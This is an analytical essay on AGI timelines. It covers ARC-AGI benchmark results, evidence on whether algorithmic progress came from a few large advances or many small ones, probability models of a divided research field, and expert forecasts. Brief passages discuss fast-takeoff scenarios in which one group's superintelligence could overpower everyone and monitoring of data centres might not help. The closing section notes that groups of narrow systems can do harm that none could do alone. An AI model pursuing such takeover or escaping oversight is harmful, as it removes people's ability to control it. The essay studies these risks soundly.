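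The ARC-AGI tests are a better record because Chollet designed them to expose AI systems' difficulty in learning something new from little experience. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own figures.

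A system can pass ARC-AGI-2 without learning as efficiently as a person. Developers can train a model on large numbers of generated puzzles like those in the test, much as Sutskever's first student practises for 10,000 hours. A model can also try many possible rules before it answers. The score measures whether the answer is right, not how much training the model needed. Chollet's textbook Deep Learning with Python also says that a language model can do significantly worse when the names in a passage or the variables in a piece of code are changed. A model that scores well on one set of puzzles may still have this weakness on other tasks.

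ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gave the best leading model 0.50% when it released the games in March 2026. Less than six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it gave Astra 62.7%, using the same standard software to connect the model to the games.

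Even so, the games are small worlds with fixed rules and clear goals, whereas a new employee may get vague instructions and contradictory feedback. A player also doesn't need to remember what it has learned after the game ends. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. Better handling of temporary memory evidently made a big difference. Engineers may be able to work around a missing ability this way, at least on short tasks, without changing the model's weights. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

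These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on neural networks could never do such tasks. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's view, because he expected models to do well on tests and still learn less efficiently than people. To test his view, researchers would have to limit the amount of relevant training, or give a system a job for several months and measure how much it improved.

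### Necessary parts and alternative methods

Marcus and Bengio disagreed about whether AI needs symbols, but both co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Even when a sceptic and a believer accept the same list of what is missing, they can draw opposite conclusions from it. A longer list makes general AI harder to achieve if every item is required, because one unsolved problem is enough to prevent it, but easier if the items are separate ways to succeed, because only one has to work.

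Abilities and methods are easy to confuse here. Memory, reasoning and planning are abilities, and a system that matches people at most cognitive work probably needs all of them to some degree. Longer context windows, written notes, and small weight changes for each user are methods of providing memory, and only one of them has to work well enough. So the structure is closer to

general AI = memory AND generalisation AND planning AND …

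memory = longer context OR written notes OR weight changes OR …

Memory is one unsolved problem, however many approaches to it have failed, and promising approaches to it are not evidence of progress on generalisation. Some problems may also share a cause. If Sutskever is right, poor generalisation explains why models need so much data, make strange mistakes and are hard to teach human values, so a single discovery could solve several problems at once.

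Some missing parts may not be necessary. Karpathy thought AI might manage without a cerebellum, and Amodei thinks it may manage without continual learning. An AI also doesn't need every human ability to help researchers find the missing ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it adds that AI able to design its own successor is "not inevitable". Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. In October 2025, Karpathy thought models were particularly bad at writing code unlike any that already existed, which new AI research often requires. This was one reason he expected slower progress than others did. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, and *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that his job is to build a team that uses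 Claude to speed up pretraining research.

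## Has progress come from a few large advances or many small ones?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or months.

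Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did, with many people improving many technologies over decades, while Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could put one team far ahead. After their 2011 debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. He gave new designs little credit, and thought it very unlikely that one would let a tiny team take over the world within weeks.

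Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in the 1990s. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Hanson's argument that if most progress came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one short page. Anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else, which Hanson said was far from true. Yudkowsky replied by citing research on evolution, which suggested that the sizes of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution. Small steps are common and large ones rare, but the largest tenth still produce about a third of the total change. AI progress could likewise depend on both large and small advances.

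The size of the advances affects how suddenly AI could improve and how far one team could get ahead. A thousand improvements of 1% each would make training about 21,000 times as efficient, and three improvements of 28× each would do about the same. A team that kept ten of the 1% improvements secret would be about 10% ahead, while a team that kept one 28× improvement secret would be 28 times as efficient as its rivals, and outsiders might have no warning. But teams don't always keep large advances secret. For example, Google published the transformer, and its competitors built on it.

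### Estimates from published models

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same performance. If it needs a third as much, the gain is 3×.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted scaling laws that allowed for improvement over time, and estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain in efficiency of about 2.8× a year. Their 90% interval for the halving time was about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 64× to 1.5×. An earlier version of the paper gave a narrower 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, although a 95% interval would normally be wider than a 90% one.

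A smooth trend through 200 results can't settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because it doesn't identify which innovations produced the gains. The method also doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, as the researchers told CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory.

Even the overall rate of progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, collects estimates from around 1.1× to 300× a year. Its writer, who worked on one of the estimates, admits he had implicitly assumed that all developers had equally good methods and data at any one time. A critic says correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The writer's best guess is about 10× a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between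 2× and 50×.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that this kind of progress was 16× to 60× a year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the post objected that most of this result came from a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3. If a developer uses far more computing power than necessary to reach a certain level, the next developer to reach it will appear to have made a breakthrough.

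### Removing innovations one at a time

To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same error (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). The components included the function inside each artificial neuron, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the procedure for adjusting the weights.

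Most of these changes gave gains of less than 2×, and some made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped, so the combined changes gave a total of only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual results, including the move to transformers. Combining developers' separate claims of improvement will probably overestimate the total in the same way.

A total of 7.9× is far smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' estimates imply for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading kind of recurrent (word-by-word) network before 2017, at a range of sizes. They then extrapolated the trends to the computing power developers were using in 2023.

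| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because gains multiply. If two changes each give a 10× gain, each accounts for half of the 100× total. By this measure, a single design change produced almost three-quarters of the progress, which looks much more like Yudkowsky's view than Hanson's.

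The evidence for the size of that change is thin, though. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure assumes over 100,000 times the computing power of the largest LSTM run. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. If the difference between the two trends were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485× to 35,860×, although the two largest changes would still account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTMs, since few people have tried to scale them. They didn't test improvements in data.

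### How an advance can look small at first

In these experiments, error fell as computing power C rose, roughly according to

transformer: error − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: error − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is the part of the error that more computing power can't remove. The transformer's exponent is further from zero, so its error falls faster. To match a transformer that gets ten times more computing power, an LSTM needs about 24 times more (10 raised to the power 0.093/0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4× with every tenfold increase in its computing power. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9× at a high level of error and 29× at a lower one, and estimated about 77× for the scale of 2017.

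The balance between parameters and data also mattered more as models grew. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computing power to add parameters. With ten times the computing power, a developer who followed their rule would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The mistake made little difference at small scale, which helps explain why nobody corrected it sooner.

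An old advance can therefore look like a series of new ones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose transformers were 10 times as efficient as LSTMs in 2018 and 100 times as efficient in 2025, only because training runs had become larger. Even if nobody had improved the transformer in those seven years, comparing each year's models with LSTMs would show a tenfold gain, while comparing them with the 2018 transformer would show none.

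*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the original figures from Gundlach and colleagues' paper to separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of scale. With the real growth in computing power, the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 was about 21,400×. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have been about 155×, nearly all of it from the transformer. The estimate may understate the effect of scale, because it assumes a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Other studies estimate that these designs give a gain of 7× or 20× in large runs.

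So Hanson was also partly right. The transformer was a large advance, but developers got most of the benefit gradually, by running a known method on more hardware. That makes a sudden jump less likely, but it favours rich companies, because a developer with a small budget gets much less from the same idea. A small laboratory may also fail to recognise a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale.

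Many small improvements may matter more in data than in network design. Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that most of the measured progress could come from better data, including text that a large model generates to train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained on a large one's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing power.

Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of tests, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from software that suits the chips. The breakdown is a guess, but it shows how several moderate improvements can multiply into a large one without any single breakthrough.

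### Were reasoning models a large advance?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Forethought thinks this training probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would, though the models cost considerably more to run.

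A 10× gain would equal a little over two years of normal progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, or one year at the Epoch newsletter's best guess. Either figure would make reasoning a large advance, but a much smaller one than the transformer appears to have been by 2023. Computing power may also be the wrong measure. Byrnes leaves reasoning out of his efficiency figures because he thinks it changed what models can do in ways that don't translate into computing power. A commenter on an earlier version of his post disagreed, arguing that a much smaller model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it.

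Reasoning models also depended on earlier progress. Reinforcement learning was an old method, but it can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing anything to reward. If it succeeds once in ten, 1,000 attempts produce about 100 successes. Larger and better-trained models may have started succeeding often enough for a modest change in training to suddenly have a large effect. Forethought thinks the gains from reasoning probably grow with scale too, but no experiment has measured this clearly.

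Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted but hasn't increased.

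This is good evidence that progress on benchmarks sped up. It is weaker evidence that reasoning models caused the change. The estimated date of the change, April 2024, comes from fitting two straight lines to the scores, and it falls months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. Spending and data were also changing during this period. Benchmarks include many mathematics and programming problems, which suit reasoning models well, so the index may exaggerate these models' effect on other work.

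A faster trend doesn't show whether progress came from one idea or many, either. The scores could look the same whether developers spent two years extending one large advance or made dozens of unrelated improvements. But the scores are evidence against any team having recently made a lasting leap of the kind Yudkowsky described. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, while using less computing power for training.

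### A simple method that nobody has found

Byrnes expects a much larger jump from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that the human brain proves such a core exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and evolution made few changes between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors needed to do on the savannah.

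Byrnes thinks that if researchers worked out this method, they could train a human-level system on about one gaming graphics chip. He also thinks they would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. His reason is that language models get a quick start by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. He argues that anything that could stop it from surpassing people would also stop it from doing impressive work, and that its developers would have solved most of the problems by the time anyone noticed the method.

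Such a jump could produce superintelligence before its developers had released a product, and the first group to build it could overpower everyone else. The method might not stay with that group, though. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups would have enough computing power to use it once they knew how, so he doubts that monitoring large data centres would help much.

The history of technology makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The research group AI Impacts has measured sudden jumps in past technologies in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record usually rises by 2% a year and a new design raises it by 22%, the design delivers ten years of progress at once. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of the kind he expects are rare where large profits are available, since someone has usually found the idea already. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels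 on suitcases. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for years, although suitcase design never attracted the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on AI.

A stronger objection is that people would probably build a worse version of the method first. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that early versions would be inefficient, would need huge data centres, and might work best combined with language models. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Even a simple idea can take a long time to work out. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took years.

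He also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Computers took many years to go from skilled amateur to champion at chess and Go, and programs that used human games and rules of thumb became quite strong during that time. He estimates that AlphaZero would need roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power to reach a strongly superhuman level than to reach a skilled human one, if its developers chose the best settings for each level.

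Byrnes replies that early versions could exist for years without mattering, because they wouldn't do anything that language models couldn't already do. Another commenter points out that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. But a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors improved the design gradually.

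The history of language models gives some support to each side. Byrnes estimates that better learning methods have brought a gain of perhaps 10× since 2018, not counting the transformer and the corrected balance of parameters and data. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. However, the transformer is the largest advance anyone has measured in this field, and its benefits came gradually, on large computers, and at several competing companies. The method Byrnes envisions would have to differ in all three respects.

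## Does a divided field reach general AI later?

Dividing AI research among many groups and approaches could delay general AI, because each approach gets less money and fewer people. It could also bring general AI sooner, because someone may be working on an approach that succeeds where the most popular one fails. Which effect is larger can depend on whether we look five years ahead or thirty.

### The argument from lack of coordination

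One argument for thinking that general AI is a long way off runs as follows:

1. Only a large, coordinated effort could build general AI.
2. There is no such effort, because AI researchers work on separate problems.
3. Therefore, general AI is far off.

Few people defend exactly this argument in print. Robin Hanson came close, but he expected slow progress because AI needed so many improvements, not because nobody was coordinating them. Recent sceptics tend to rely on measurements instead. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data collected inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, popular forecasts are too fast however well coordinated the field is.

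The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because someone could start a coordinated effort soon. The US government set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in 1945. A complete lack of coordination in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about the state of the field in 2035.

The second premise is true of the field as a whole but false of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each coordinate their own work towards AGI.

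The first premise is also doubtful, because advances that people made for other purposes can combine. OpenAI built its GPT models from a design created for translation, a type of chip first developed for video games, and text that people had put online for their own reasons. Nobody had coordinated the people behind them.

A divided field could still reach general AI later, because some organisation has to put the parts together and everyone might neglect an essential one. But a missing part becomes more valuable as the others improve. If a model could do everything an accountant does except remember clients from one month to the next, any company that supplied the memory would have a very profitable product. This incentive is strongest for gaps that customers notice and weaker for basic research that might take 20 years to pay off.

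### Routes and parts

Having more routes to general AI raises the chance that at least one succeeds only to the extent that the routes can fail separately. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 20% chance of success by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. If they all succeed or all fail together, for instance because they depend on the same untested idea, that chance is only 20%.

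If general AI needs several parts, though, their independence lowers the chance of having them all. Suppose it needs three, such as memory, planning and reliable generalisation, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by the date. If they are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If all three depend on one discovery, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance is 80%.

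| | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes at 20% each, one needed | 49% | 20% |
| Three parts at 80% each, all needed | 51% | 80% |

A unified field is less likely to reach general AI if every route shares one weakness, and more likely to if one method can supply every part that general AI needs. People who find the variety of AI research reassuring are usually thinking of the parts, which they picture as a long list of separate problems that researchers must solve one by one.

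The two cases can also combine, because researchers may have several ways to supply each part. If two independent methods of providing memory each have a 55% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 80%. If planning and generalisation also have two such methods each, the chance of getting all three parts is again 51%. A third method for each part raises it to 75%. A field that looks divided because it is trying nine methods may therefore be closer to general AI than one trying six, provided the three extra methods don't take resources from the other six.

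A sceptic could reply that combining the parts is another required part. If this also has an independent 80% chance, the 51% falls to 41%. That reduction matters, but it is far from showing that general AI can't arrive soon.

### An invented example with dates

These calculations leave out time and cost. The next example includes both. It uses invented numbers to show how the reasoning works, not to estimate when general AI will arrive.

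Suppose there are four routes to general AI, each with a 50% chance of being viable, meaning that enough work on it would eventually succeed. If the whole field works on one viable route, it succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, which gives an 18% chance of success in the first year and 63% within five years. A quarter of the field's effort produces a rate of only 0.025 a year, an eighth as much, because doubling the effort more than doubles the rate. For example, four laboratories that pool their chips might manage a training run too large for any one of them.

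With n independent routes, and a success rate of r for each viable one, the chance of general AI by year t is

chance = 1 − (1 − ½ × (1 − e^(−rt)))ⁿ

Here e^(−rt) is the chance that a viable route still hasn't succeeded after t years, and ½ is the chance that the route is viable. A field that puts everything into one route has a 32% chance of success by year 5, half the 63% chance for a route known to be viable. By year 30 the field's chance has levelled off at its maximum of 50%, because a viable route would almost certainly have succeeded by then.

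If the field divides its effort equally between the four routes, each has about a 6% chance of succeeding by year 5 and a 26% chance by year 30. The chance that at least one succeeds is 22% by year 5 and 71% by year 30. The divided field is less likely than the concentrated one to have reached general AI until shortly before year 14, and more likely after that.

This result depends on increasing returns to effort. If returns are proportional, a quarter of the effort gives a quarter of the rate, or 0.05 a year. Dividing the field then gives a 37% chance of reaching general AI by year 5 and 86% by year 30, both higher than if the field concentrates on one route. The two strategies start with the same chance per year, but a concentrated field keeps losing time if its only route is a dead end.

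Research probably has increasing returns at some stages and diminishing returns at others. Once an idea needs a full-sized training run, spreading money thinly could be very wasteful. Earlier, people can test many ideas cheaply, and doubling the number of people looking for the same idea may just mean that two of them find it at about the same time. Total effort isn't fixed, either. If some investors would pay only for an alternative to language models, supporting that alternative takes nothing from work on language models.

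### Switching, evidence and shared flaws

The concentrated field does badly in the long run only because it never switches routes. If it worked on one route at a time and moved to the next after seven and a half years without success, its chance of reaching general AI by year 5 would still be 32%, but its chance by year 30 would rise to 86%. Under increasing returns, both chances are higher than those of the equally divided field.

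A sensible field would want to switch routes after enough failure. After seven and a half years without success, the chance that the first route is viable falls from 50% to 18%, while the untried ones are still at 50%. In practice, though, it is hard to know when a route has failed. François Chollet has said that a few billion dollars can always get a little more out of scaling. If so, there may never be an obvious moment to stop. If the field waits 15 years before it switches, its chance of success by year 30 is 72%, about the same as if it had divided its effort from the start.

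Switching routes is also harder to fund when investors have lost confidence. Suppose the first route fails after seven and a half years, funding dries up for ten, and the field spends the remaining twelve and a half years on a second route. The field then has a 67% chance of reaching general AI by year 30.

Concentrating on one route is more attractive when there is good evidence that it is viable. If the favoured route has an 80% chance of being viable and the others still have 50% each, concentrating on it gives a 51% chance of reaching general AI by year 5 and 80% by year 30. Dividing the effort equally gives 24% and 77%. In this example, concentrating gives a higher chance at both dates if the favoured route's chance of being viable is above about 75%.

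Concentrating effort is also better if the routes could share a flaw, so that either all four are viable or none is. In that case, dividing the effort gives a 20% chance of general AI by year 5 and 48% by year 30, slightly worse than concentrating it even in the long run. Most well-funded alternatives to language models still depend on training neural networks in the usual way, so the real field is somewhere between this case and full independence.

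| How the field uses its effort | By year 5 | By year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One route, no switching | 32% | 50% |
| Four independent routes | 22% | 71% |
| Four independent routes, proportional returns | 37% | 86% |
| One route at a time, switching every 7.5 years | 32% | 86% |
| One route at a time, switching after 15 years | 32% | 72% |
| One route with an 80% chance of being viable | 51% | 80% |
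| Four independent routes, one of them with that 80% chance | 24% | 77% |
| Four routes that share a flaw or none | 20% | 48% |
| 90% on one route, the rest shared by three others | 29% | 52% |

The last row is probably the closest to how AI companies spend their money today. A small hedge adds very little on its own, because increasing returns leave the minor routes almost no chance. It mainly helps by keeping some people working on the alternatives, so the field can switch quickly. Such a field has nearly the same near-term chance of reaching general AI as a fully concentrated one. Its long-term chance could be anywhere from about 50% to above 80%, depending on how soon it recognises that the main route has failed.

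### Starting from the record of other fields

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimates when AGI will arrive without looking at how AI works. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI, and whether anyone had built AGI. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate is a "prior", a starting point that people should adjust in the light of other evidence.

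The simplest version treats each year as one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the model. Under a rule proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, 64 attempts had failed, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance by 2036.

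Davidson rejects this result because the rule gives a chance of 1/2 before any attempts. Someone who had used it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability. He replaces the 1/2 with a "first-trial probability", 1/γ, which represents how hard the task looked at the start. In his preferred version the chance of success in the next year is

1/(γ + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

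m/(γ + n + m − 1)

His central choice for γ is 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance within 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%. The record of failure lowers the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who thinks AGI is extremely unlikely by 2036 must therefore have reasons other than that record, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

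Davidson bases γ = 300 mainly on ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop, which he considers the most relevant comparison. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he cautiously estimates that such a field has a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to γ = 300. A more optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, corresponds to γ = 50. He also considers how often technologies transform work and society, and how long mathematicians take to settle famous conjectures. His data on conjectures are the best he has, but he thinks they are the least relevant, and he calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

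He then counts trials by growth in research effort instead of by years. If each trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of work that AI researchers have done, his central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%. Combining the versions, and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he gets 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

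The assumption that AI research is one field matters most when choosing what to compare it with. If AI were only a collection of unrelated projects, it wouldn't be a field explicitly trying to build AGI, and the record of such fields would be less relevant. A critic could then use a larger γ, such as 1,000, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 in the simple yearly version from 4.2% to 1.5%. But the comparison requires only a serious and sustained effort, which a minority of AI researchers could supply.

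The version that counts researchers' work treats all of it as one pool, although most AI researchers aren't trying to build AGI. Division in the field affects this version less than it appears to, because each trial is a percentage increase in work. If a tenth of AI research has always contributed to AGI, the relevant total is a tenth as large but grows by the same percentage every year, so it produces the same number of trials. If the share has been rising, the relevant work has grown faster than Davidson assumes.

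The version that counts computing power follows only the largest system, so it assumes that computing power is concentrated. Davidson expected the computing power behind that system to grow between about 2,000 and 2 million times from 2020 to 2036. If rival groups split the chips equally between four systems, each would have a quarter as much. On the percentage scale he uses, this would remove between a tenth and a fifth of the expected growth. That would delay AGI, but it isn't a reason to expect it centuries later.

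Davidson also models AGI as several independent parts, all of them necessary. For γ = 300, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with 100. The chance rises because he keeps the probability of success in the first 100 years at about 25%. If many parts are necessary, success in the early decades is unlikely, so more of that 25% falls in later years. He also assumes nothing about how many parts were finished by 2020, and someone who knew that several were still missing could reasonably give a lower estimate. He leaves the opposite case, in which AGI has several possible routes, to future research, so his estimates don't include the benefit of pursuing different routes.

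These priors are a useful check on the sceptic's argument because they leave out every recent success and still give AGI a non-negligible chance. But leaving out what today's models can do makes them a poor guide to the next five years. The yearly version with γ = 300, for example, gives only a 1.3% chance of AGI within five years of the end of 2026.

### What current forecasts assume

Surveys usually ask when something will happen, not how. Respondents to the 2012–13 survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could outperform people at every task. The 2047 date is within the 2040 to 2050 range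 from the much smaller survey a decade earlier.

When asked about jobs instead of tasks, the researchers gave even odds of every occupation being fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job. The question about jobs may lead people to picture separate technologies for replacing surgeons, plumbers and judges, while the question about tasks suggests one very capable machine. If so, the answers depend partly on an unstated assumption about how unified AI will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that wording strongly affects the results of such surveys, and that they may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field.

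The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

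Any route could satisfy this definition, so a panellist could expect language models to fail and still say 2050, because another approach might work by then. But the panel's short-term forecasts were cautious. Panellists forecast how long a software task an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR added a model to its results that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

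The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relies much more on the present route. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a forecast based on "coding uplift", the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so

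months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the date would be early 2030.

The group also extrapolated company revenue and the length of task that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considers somewhat encouraging. But the methods are not independent, because each estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) an automated coder would need and assumes that present trends in effective compute lead to one. If the current approach stalls, all three will probably be wrong, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would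 be.

Forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

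| Forecast | Event | Date with even odds | Assumes a particular route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 | No |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines better at every task | 2047 | No |
| AI Impacts, jobs | Every occupation automatable | 2116 | No |
| Davidson | AGI | After 2100 | No, but assumes a field that is trying |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by the panel's agreement | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
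| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Yes |

The dates are for different events, so they aren't directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher might come some time before general AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and considers none of them especially reliable, although every group has shortened its estimates in recent years.

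Someone who doubts that the present route leads to general AI should give the 2027 forecast much less weight, but has less reason to change the survey dates, which already allow for other routes. The forecasters themselves leave some room for failure. In August the model's estimate was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

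Success with language models could also speed up work on other approaches. If the models became good enough to do most AI research but were still not general, a company could set thousands of copies to work on the neglected approaches. Trying several approaches at once would then take far fewer people away from the main one, although the copies would still use chips that the main one needs.

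## If general capability comes from many systems working together, is the risk lower?

General AI might turn out to be a group of systems, none of which is general by itself. Such a group can do harm that none of its members could do alone, and tests of the members may not reveal the danger. Some people find the prospect of a group reassuring because a program that only translates or plans routes seems unlikely to take over anything, but this reasoning considers each program only in isolation.

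### General capability as a set of services

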